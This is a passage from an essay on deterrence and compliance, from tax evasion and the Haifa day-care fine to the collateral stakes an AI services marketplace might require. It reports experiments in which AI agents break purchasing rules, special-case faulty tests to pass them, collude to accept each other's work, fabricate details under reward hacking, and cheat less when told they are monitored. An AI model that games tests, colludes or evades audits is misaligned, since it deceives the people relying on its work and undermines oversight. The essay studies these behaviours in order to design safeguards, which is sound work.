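The drawback is a much lower *p*. If such a rule detected 2 per cent of defections, the stake needed to deter a $1,000 temptation would be about $50,000. If it also wrongly penalised one honest deal in a million, the average wrongful loss per honest deal would be only 5 cents, but locking up the stake for a single day would cost about $11, more than twice the profit on the job. An agent that can choose how to cheat would also avoid leaving the kind of evidence the rule requires. To deter it, the service would have to act on less certain evidence as well,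 with a smaller penalty and a right of appeal in those cases.

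## Why people comply more than the penalty predicts

People pay far more tax than the deterrence condition predicts. Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income Tax Evasion*, applied Becker's reasoning to a taxpayer who decides how much income to declare. Declared income is taxed at a rate *t*. With probability *p*, the authorities discover undeclared income and charge it at a higher rate *π*, which covers both the tax and the penalty. Hiding some income pays whenever

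*pπ* < *t*.

Suppose the tax rate is 30 per cent, the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, and the penalty is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, as is usual in the United States. Hiding $100 of income then saves $30 in tax but carries a 1 per cent chance of paying $36, an average cost of 36 cents. Reporting the income would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery were above 83 per cent. With the 75 per cent American penalty for civil fraud, it would still have to be above 57 per cent.

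The IRS audited about 1.1 per cent of individual returns in 2010 and has audited a smaller share since. Yet it estimates that taxpayers pay about 85 per cent of their taxes voluntarily and on time.

Risk aversion cannot explain the difference. Economists measure it with a coefficient that is higher for people who dislike gambles more, and common estimates run from about 1 to 5. In this example, someone with an income of $100,000 would hide all of it unless their coefficient were above 14, and would evade more than a tenth of the tax unless it were above 120.

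### Income that somebody else reports

For most income, the audit rate greatly understates *p*. Employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, so a computer can find a missing amount without an audit. If the chance of discovery is 95 per cent, hiding $100 costs $34.20 on average and saves only $30.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested this explanation in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that the chance was 50 per cent.

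The audits found that people had evaded tax on well under 1 per cent of the income that third parties reported, but on about two fifths of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so total evasion was small. Past audits and warning letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was almost no evasion to deter. The pattern is similar in the United States, where the IRS estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of wages but more than half of the income that nobody else reports.

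This explains most of the puzzle without assuming that people are honest. The model still predicts that people facing a 1 per cent risk would hide all their self-reported income, not the two fifths found in the Danish audits. But those audits must have missed some evasion. Feinstein estimated that American examiners found about half of it. If the Danish auditors did no better, the true figure would be around four fifths.

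A marketplace for AI services could use third-party reports too. Many providers rent their chips from a cloud company, which could tell the marketplace how much computing each provider used. If providers forfeited their stake in 90 per cent of substitutions because of these reports, and the cloud company did not collude with them, the smallest stake that would deter substitution would be about 1.1 times the gain from it.

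### Giving small chances too much weight

People may also respond to a small probability as if it were larger. In *Why Do People Pay Taxes?*, Alm, McClelland and Schulze (1992) paid laboratory subjects an income, asked them to declare it for tax and audited some at random. The subjects knew the audit rate, but many declared more than would have maximised their expected earnings. The researchers concluded that some but not all subjects gave too much weight to the low chance of an audit.

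Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used people's choices between gambles to estimate a formula for how they weight probabilities. For losses, it implies that a typical person treats a 1 per cent chance as about 4 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as about 17 per cent. At a detection probability of 1 per cent, a stake of about 25 times the gain would deter this person, compared with 100 times for someone who weighs the odds correctly. At 10 per cent, the stakes needed are about 6 and 10 times the gain.

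Overweighting on this scale is much too weak to explain tax compliance by itself. In the example above, it raises the perceived cost of hiding $100 from 36 cents to $1.43, but hiding the money still saves $30 in tax.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know their true chance of being caught. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on perceived risk, Tyler (2024) argues that law enforcement relies heavily on people overestimating that chance. When the police publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, for example, offences fell at first but returned to their old level once drivers realised that the risk was still low.

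Tyler also cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's estimate that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect on behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overweight small risks. The findings possibly conflict because experimenters tell subjects the odds, whereas in daily life people may dismiss a remote risk altogether. People also differ, as Alm and colleagues found. A service that reduced its stakes because people tend to overweight small risks would fail to deter those who ignore them.

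### Dislike of lying

Many people tell the truth even when nobody could catch them in a lie. In a common experiment, subjects roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. The experimenter cannot tell whether any particular report is false, so the detection probability is zero and the theory predicts that everyone will claim the highest payment.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die roll pays $1 to $6, subjects would average $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone lied to get the most money. The average result in the studies corresponds to about $4.10. Larger payments made little difference, although few experiments offered more than modest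 sums. From further experiments, Abeler and colleagues concluded that people care both about being honest and about appearing honest to others.

In the tax experiment by Alm and colleagues, subjects behaved the same whether the instructions mentioned taxes or used neutral terms. This suggests that a moral objection specific to tax evasion did not drive their compliance, though a general dislike of making false reports may still have contributed.

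If cheating feels as bad to a person as losing *m* dollars, the deterrence condition for a bond becomes

*S* > (*g* − *m*)/*p*.

If cheating gains a person $3 and the detection probability is 1 per cent, a stake of $200 instead of $300 is enough to deter someone who would pay $1 to avoid cheating. When the gain is below $1, this person needs no stake. A dislike of cheating may explain why many people report small amounts of income that they could safely hide.

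### Legitimate authority

Tyler argues that people obey rules when they believe the authority is entitled to make them. According to Tyler, studies that compare this belief, called legitimacy, with fear of punishment find that legitimacy affects compliance more. Legitimacy depends mainly on whether people think the authority follows fair procedures. They want a chance to state their case, consistent and unbiased decisions, an explanation of the outcome and respectful treatment.

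By comparison, perceived risk has a weak effect. Tyler cites a 1993 study of drug laws in which people's estimates of the risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Legitimacy also makes people more willing to report crimes and help investigators, which raises the detection probability for others.

Much of this research correlates people's opinions of the authorities with their behaviour, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Breaking the law may, for instance, lead people to think badly of the police. One experiment provides more direct evidence that fairness and enforcement can work together. The police concentrated officers in high-crime areas and trained them to treat people fairly. Crime fell, and residents' view of the police improved.

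The people who run AI agents may also be more willing to follow the rules and report others who cheat if the procedures are fair, for example if they can see the evidence and appeal a forfeiture. This affects an agent's behaviour only if its operator controls whether it cheats.

### A fine that increased lateness

Penalties can also weaken the motives that keep people honest. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with children whose parents came after closing time. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, at six randomly chosen centres for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine 12 weeks later.

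| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at the day-care centres that introduced a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Teachers always knew who was late, so a low detection probability cannot explain the result. The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter cost, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have stopped late pickups.

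Many readers have concluded that the fine turned a moral obligation into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve morality. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as the centre expelling their child. Suppose a parent believed that each late arrival carried a 2 per cent chance of an expulsion that would cost the family 1,000 shekels. The expected penalty was then 20 shekels. If the notice of the fine convinced the parent that nothing worse than a 10-shekel fine could happen, the expected penalty fell to 10 shekels. On this account, lateness rose because the expected penalty fell, as the deterrence condition predicts. Parents still knew this after the fine ended, which would explain why they continued to arrive late.

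The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in a 2005 post on Econlib, complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records for the study and that the researchers had not let him speak to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* also includes a seventh centre with a fine, where late arrivals stayed at about six a week. They left it out of the published paper, explaining that two of the original 12 centres had incomplete records, whereas the draft mentions only one. Including the seventh centre would not change the conclusion, because the average number of late arrivals at the centres with a fine would still have risen from 7.8 to 14.9 a week.

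*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family separately. As in the first experiment, lateness rose at the centres with a fine, of which there were six, mostly among families that had often been late before. It rose further when the fine ended.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Is a fine still a price?*, which described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and asked how they would behave. The fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves and did not change their moral view of being late. But the surveys measured only what people said they would do, and people may not predict their own lateness well.

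A French town had better results with real fines. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late arrivals at Asnières-sur-Seine's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town began fining late parents in January 2013. The town had first consulted parents and told them how lateness affected the staff. The fines increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases, so parents had no reason to think a small payment was the worst that could happen.

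Deschamps and Pénin believe that these features explain the difference from Haifa. They cannot tell which feature mattered, or rule out other changes between the two years, because the town introduced everything at once and had no centres without fines for comparison. Lateness also started much lower, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups, compared with nearly 5 per cent at the Haifa centres that introduced the fine.

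A service that takes a small, fixed part of the stake for each defection could create the same problem as the Haifa fine. Operators might treat the forfeiture as the price of substituting a cheaper model. The service can avoid this by making the forfeiture larger than *g*/*p*, or by stating that it may also expel operators that cheat.

### Certainty and severity

*Economics of Crime* (Eide, Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) surveys statistical studies and reports that most found that a higher probability of punishment deters crime, and that greater severity does too, but less. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of later evidence, concludes more narrowly that the certainty of being caught deters people, and that there is little evidence on whether the certainty of conviction or punishment after that does.

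Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment especially convincing. Two examined whether young people offend less once they are old enough to be tried in adult courts, where the risk of prison is higher, and neither found a clear fall. A study of longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, found no effect. California's "three strikes" law reduced the arrest rate by about 20 per cent among people with two serious convictions, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The largest effect came from an experiment in which courts threatened people who had not paid their fines with a short but nearly certain stay in jail.

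The evidence on policing is more consistent. During terror alerts in Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall rose by about half, according to anecdotal reports, and crime fell significantly. In a Minneapolis experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. After German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, robberies rose sharply. Fraud, which is closer to what a dishonest AI provider does, rose less.

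Becker showed that, for a risk-neutral offender, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the probability of punishment. These findings seem to contradict that result, but even a risk-neutral offender might respond more to the probability of punishment than to the size of the penalty in these settings, for three reasons.

Part of a long prison sentence lies in the distant future. If a person gives each year 10 per cent less weight than the one before, doubling a sentence from 10 to 20 years makes it only about 35 per cent worse. A service takes an agent's stake all at once, so doubling the stake doubles the loss.

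People who are caught can also lose a job or the respect of friends, whatever the sentence. Suppose these losses are equivalent to $10,000, the fine is $5,000 and the chance of being caught is 1 per cent. The expected loss is $150. Doubling the probability raises it to $300, but doubling the fine raises it only to $200. Similarly, if an agent would lose future business as well as its stake, doubling the probability raises its expected loss more than doubling the stake does.

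Finally, a police officer on the street can stop a crime from succeeding, which removes the gain as well as raising the risk of punishment. Nagin believes police deter crime mainly this way, rather than by catching offenders afterwards. Random audits of finished work don't have this effect.

The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a large bond with rare audits to work well on people, though it does not show that such a bond would fail. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an earlier essay by Nagin for policymakers, warns that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

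### Which explanations apply to any agent

Third-party reporting would deter any agent, human or AI, that responds to expected losses, because it raises the actual probability of detection. Losses beyond the formal penalty would also deter such an agent, as long as it or its operator suffers them. A small fine could encourage any agent to cheat if the agent learned from it that the worst penalty was smaller than it had feared.

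People overweight small chances, dislike lying and respect legitimate authority. An agent that simply maximised its expected earnings would have none of these traits, so evidence from people could make a stake that is far too small look adequate. If cheating gains $3 and has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, a person who treats that chance as 4 per cent and would pay $1 to avoid cheating is deterred by a stake of about $50, while the maximising agent needs $300. Some AI agents may have acquired similar traits from human writing or from their training, but only tests on the agents themselves can show whether they have.

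## How AI agents respond to penalties and audits

An AI agent may keep an agreement because it was trained to follow rules, because it calculates from the stated odds that cheating loses money, or because penalties during training made it habitually avoid certain behaviour. An agent trained to follow rules should do so even when cheating is profitable, while one that calculates should change its behaviour when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. A habit may outlast the penalty that created it. Collateral works mainly through calculation, so its effect depends on how much of an agent's honesty comes from calculation. Experiments published in 2026 found signs of all three mechanisms, often in different models facing the same choice.

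### Fines on a purchasing agent

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose one of five printer toner suppliers. A state regulation on purchases above $1,000 favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. It also brought faster delivery.

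The researchers worded the rule as a command, as a neutral statement that the regulation existed, or as explicitly optional. They combined each wording with four levels of enforcement and ran most combinations 25 times per model. They described the odds of an audit to the agents only in words. Okamoto and colleagues took "unlikely but possible", "possible" and "likely" to mean about 20, 50 and 80 per cent, which gives expected fines of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. A risk-neutral buyer would break the rule in the first case, be indifferent in the second and comply in the third.

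Averaged across the twelve models, compliance was as follows:

| Wording of the rule | No fine mentioned | $2,400, unlikely | $4,800, possible | $7,200, likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral statement | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Explicitly optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Compliance with an optional rule rose with each increase in enforcement, as deterrence theory predicts. But when the rule was a command, almost every agent obeyed it without any fine, and mentioning a small fine reduced compliance.

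Compliance varied widely between models, from 43.5 per cent for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B over all twelve combinations. Under the command, the small fine cut compliance from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100 to 48 for Gemma 4 and from 83 to 62 for GLM. The large, likely fine restored Gemini's compliance to 100 per cent. The other nine models stayed at 84 per cent or above under the command, and five of them complied every time. Under the neutral wording, the small fine did lower compliance for some of those nine, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which fell from 60 to 8 per cent, and Kimi K2.5, which fell from 93 to 40.

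Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the day-care fine in Haifa and conclude that naming a penalty turns a prohibition into a cost. The results for the optional rule fit that account, because there was no obligation for a fine to displace. However, a purely calculating agent, like the parents in Haifa, might behave the same way if it had already feared something worse than a small fine. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The neutral versions also differed in more than the fine, because only the one without a fine ended by mentioning that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the rule.

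Compliance rose, often sharply, when the employee asking for toner added that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order. With the neutral wording and the small fine of $2,400, it rose from 8 to 92 per cent in Grok, from 12 to 80 per cent in Gemini and from 38 to 100 per cent in Kimi, but only from 16 to 24 per cent in GLM. A higher estimate of the detection probability cannot fully explain the change, because the small fine equals the saving and even certain detection would only make the agent break even. The agents may have expected the other office's larger fine, or taken the message as a reminder from the legal department. News that another office had escaped an audit reduced compliance significantly in only two models.

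### Whether agents work out the odds

Agents told to weigh a fine against the cost of compliance may not do so correctly. In another version of the toner experiment, a board policy told agents to minimise costs and to disregard an expected fine if it was smaller than the extra price of a certified supplier. With a likely fine of $7,200, the expected fine exceeds that extra price as long as the chance of a fine is above one third, so the policy gave no reason to break the rule. Yet average compliance fell from 92 to 29 per cent. The agents seem to have followed the general instruction to save money without comparing the two amounts.

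*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared how models respond to a stated incentive and to one they must work out themselves. Models chose between truthful and distorted reports about what had influenced an answer. One audit rule made it most profitable to leave influences out, and another made the truth most profitable. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each report, the models switched almost perfectly between distorted and truthful reports to match the rule. When given only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

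Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar weakness in twelve open-weight models. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, which the other accepts or rejects. A player who rejects normally gets nothing, but in one version they got 40 points, so they did better by rejecting any offer below 40. Only the one model trained specifically to reason consistently rejected such offers. Another rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. In the ordinary game, people start accepting offers at roughly thirty-odd points, so the model may have learned that threshold from accounts of human experiments.

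A service that wants calculating agents to respond to a stake should therefore tell them the result of the calculation. For instance, with an audit rate of 1 per cent and a stake of $400, it could tell them that a $3 substitution loses $1 on average. Like announcing an audit rate, this helps only if the stake is large enough.

### Habits from training and from memory

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns to produce more of those that earn high scores. The scores often come from a second model, the reward model, which can give high scores to bad answers. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model that gave higher scores to confident detail but could not check facts. After training, the model invented details about non-existent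 studies, laws and companies 97 per cent of the time, up from 83 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then added random audits. In an audit, two more reliable reward models rescored the answer, and the training program deducted a fine if the original score had been too generous by more than a set margin. They kept the audit probability times the fine rate at 1, so deterrence should be equal in every version under Becker's model. Other models judged the results by comparing the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training.

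| Audit probability | Fine rate | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in audit probability raised the preference rate by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5).

This is partly because rare large fines destabilise training. Each training step used 512 answers, of which about ten were audited at the 2 per cent rate and about 100 at the 20 per cent rate. The agent learns from how far each answer's score is above or below the others. The most negative of these differences was −28.7 with the rare fines and −7.5 with the frequent ones, so a few heavily fined answers dominated some updates. This problem would affect a real bond only if the operator trained its agent on the forfeitures.

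The audits also improved the scores themselves, which complicates the comparison. With audits of 5 per cent of answers and no fines, the preference rate was 68 per cent, about a third of the way from the result without audits to the result with fines. Wang and colleagues did not test audits without fines at 20 per cent, where better scores may explain more of the gain. The experiment shows that an equal expected fine did not produce equal behaviour, but not that frequent audits are the cheaper way to deter an agent, since they required ten times as many checks as the rare ones.

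They also tested audits aimed at suspicious answers. A program selected an answer for audit when two reward models disagreed about it by more than a threshold. If the model had learned to avoid these audits, unusually many answers should have fallen just below the threshold. The excess there was 3.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The share of answers selected for audit rose from 5 to 8.2 per cent, so the model did not evade audits on a large scale.

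Agents can also form habits without further training, from records of which actions earned rewards. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's work. A rule allowed them to accept it only after reading a complete log, but their messages were too short to hold one. Rejection was therefore the only verdict that followed the rule, but acceptance usually earned 10 points. Once a pair regularly accepted each other's work, Cahyono deducted 10 points for each acceptance that broke the rule. Acceptance then never earned more points than rejection, and detection was certain.

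| Model | Both accept, no penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with an audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect. The audit message, which named the violation, worked well only on GPT-6-Luna. In a separate test, stopping the reward left most of the collusion in place, but wiping both agents' memories at the same time ended it in every pair. A service that takes part of an agent's stake and lets the agent continue should therefore explain the violation, and the operator may also have to clear the agent's memory.

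### Telling agents that somebody is watching

Several experiments replaced the fine with a notice about monitoring. They used programming tasks in which at least one automatic test contradicts the instructions, so an agent can pass all the tests only by cheating. Agents usually cheat by adding code that returns the wrong answer the faulty test expects.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 tasks with different sentences added to its instructions:

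| Added sentence | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the session | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

All four sentences had statistically significant effects, and none mentioned a penalty. Stating the rule worked at least as well as announcing a reviewer, although the difference between one case and six could be chance. Ghosh also gave the agent a second way to run commands and falsely described it as unrecorded. An agent weighing its chance of being caught would have used it to cheat, but this did not happen in any of the four remaining cases of cheating. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but together with the effect of stating the rule, they suggest that the sentences worked more as reminders of a norm than as threats.

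In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) applied criminological theories to similar tasks. They told half of the agents that a human auditor would review all their file changes.

| Model | Cheated, no auditor mentioned | Cheated, auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
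| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

In the planned analysis of five models, the odds of cheating were 40% lower with the notice, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. Kimi and Gemini were added later. Of the seven models, only GPT-5.6 and Kimi clearly responded to the notice.

Models' stated motives did not predict which of them would respond to the auditor notice. In a separate test, Ozer and Nti asked them to imagine having human impulses and decide whether to take a shortcut. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals and never cited the risk of being caught, while DeepSeek and Qwen gave that risk as the main reason for 17 and 36 refusals respectively. Yet in the programming tasks, the notice affected only GPT-5.6 of the three. GPT-5.6 had also rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas before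 cheating in 86 per cent of the real tasks.

Telling models that they are being monitored can have no effect or an unexpected one. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models received hints with their questions. They mentioned the hints in their reasoning 20.7 per cent of the time normally and 21.8 per cent when told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, a difference that chance could easily explain.

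Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams with a shared chat and forbade them to discuss their tasks. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat raised the share who broke this rule from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Most of the forbidden messages reported a faulty test, and some addressed the team leader, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to. The rate of cheating on the tasks was 3 to 8 percentage points lower in the monitored teams, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

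DeepSeek's cheating rate rose from 78 to 98 per cent when a scripted teammate admitted to cheating, and fell to 45 per cent when the teammate described reporting the problem honestly. The Claude models never cheated in either case.

### Agents that punish one another

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players receive 20 points a round, and every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player. Each point contributed therefore benefits the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. In one variant, players can also spend 1 point to take 3 points from another player. People use this option against those who contribute little, and contributions rise.

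The option to punish did not help among AI agents. Bin Tareaf found that it reduced final contributions in four of nine models, by as much as 53 per cent of a player's points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents often punished the most conspicuous contributor, and some did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them.

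Penalties of this kind cannot deter selfishness, because honest players are at least as likely to incur them as selfish ones. No stake is large enough to fix this, just as none is when a test flags honest and dishonest providers equally often. A service should therefore not let agents vote on who forfeits a stake unless they must produce evidence. It is uncertain whether stronger models make the same mistake, because the models Bin Tareaf tested had at most 32 billion parameters and were sensitive to trivial changes. In another game, listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

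### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments put a stake at risk. In the toner experiment, the imaginary company paid the fine. The others either deducted penalties from a score or had no penalties. Cahyono cites one closer precedent, in which deposits that agents lost if caught reduced collusion among agents with a physical or simulated body. An agent might treat a loss to its operator like any other cost, or it might care less about money the operator has already locked up.

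The toner experiment also raised the fine and the chance of an audit together, so it cannot show which of them restored compliance. It gave the odds only in words, so it cannot test the multiplier 1/*p* either. Even the lowest probability the researchers had in mind, 20 per cent, is far above the rates at which bonds become very large. Wang and colleagues separated the probability from the size of the fine, but they measured what a model learned over 600 training steps, not how a finished agent responds to a stake.

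A direct test would give agents the exact odds of forfeiture. If cheating gains $3 and the chance of forfeiture is 1 per cent, an agent that maximizes its expected payoff should cheat when the stake is $250 but not when it is $350. Repeating the test with a 10 per cent chance and stakes of $25 and $35 would show whether agents trade probability against severity as the rule assumes.

Newer models may respond differently. Several models in the toner experiment already have successors, and Wang's had fewer than 2 billion parameters. The experiments with auditors included more recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the strongest available in December 2026. Of the experiments on recent models, only Cahyono's gave agents a penalty to weigh against a known gain. Better reasoning should make agents better at calculating whether cheating is profitable, which would make an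 adequate stake deter them more and an inadequate one deter them less.

### Whether trained norms justify a smaller stake

The argument for a smaller stake is that capital is expensive and many agents behave well without any stake. Suppose a defection earns the agent $1,000, costs the customer $1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of being detected. The minimum stake needed to deter it is $20,000, which costs about $31 to lock up for a week at 8 per cent a year. If, after training, only 2 per cent of agents would defect without a stake, defections would cost customers an average of $20 per job. Doing without the stake is cheaper as long as the defection rate is below about 3.1 per cent. Norms learned in training also work when the detection probability is zero, in which case no stake could deter defection.

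Gemini's compliance fell by 66 percentage points when it was told of a small fine. If its honesty norm had a constant value *m*, adding a fine could only have increased compliance, so the strength of the norm apparently depended on the penalty. A service therefore cannot deduct a fixed allowance for honesty from an agent's gain, as the earlier formula (*g* − *m*)/*p* does for a person who dislikes cheating.

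Norms also vary with the situation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 120 attempts in Ozer and Nti's tests. If those attempts were independent, a service could be 95 per cent confident that the model's defection rate was below 2.5 per cent, and might decide that no stake was necessary. Ghosh's tasks with a single altered test came with different instructions, and the same model cheated in 39 of 90 attempts at them. At that rate, customers in the example would lose an average of $433 per job.

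Pressure can make many agents fail at once. Under the neutral wording with a small fine, compliance fell to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models when the employee in the toner experiment said that delivery was urgent. An explicit instruction to obey the law regardless of the user's request fully restored compliance in only one model. Copies of the same agent are likely to share this weakness, so a service could go months without a defection and then face thousands in one week.

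The operator is an even stronger reason for caution, because it chooses the model and writes the instructions. An operator that wants to cheat can pick a model with weak norms or write a task description that looks compliant. In the toner experiment, a manager's note permitting any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. When a provider secretly replaces an expensive model with a cheap one, the model's norms may not matter, because the provider's software makes the switch.

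A service can accept a smaller stake because of an agent's trained norms if the agent itself decides whether to defect, the operator cannot change the agent's model or instructions unnoticed, and the service has tested that model with those instructions on similar jobs under pressure. Otherwise, the service should set the stake as if the agent had no norms.

Norms can still serve as an additional safeguard, since clear instructions take almost no effort to add. In a follow-up by Ozer and Nti, one sentence told agents to follow the specification and report any conflicting test. None cheated in 280 attempts, including models that had previously cheated almost every time. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions for models such as Gemini and Gemma. This makes sense when the penalty is too small to deter, but both models complied every time when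 the penalty was large and likely and the rule was a command.
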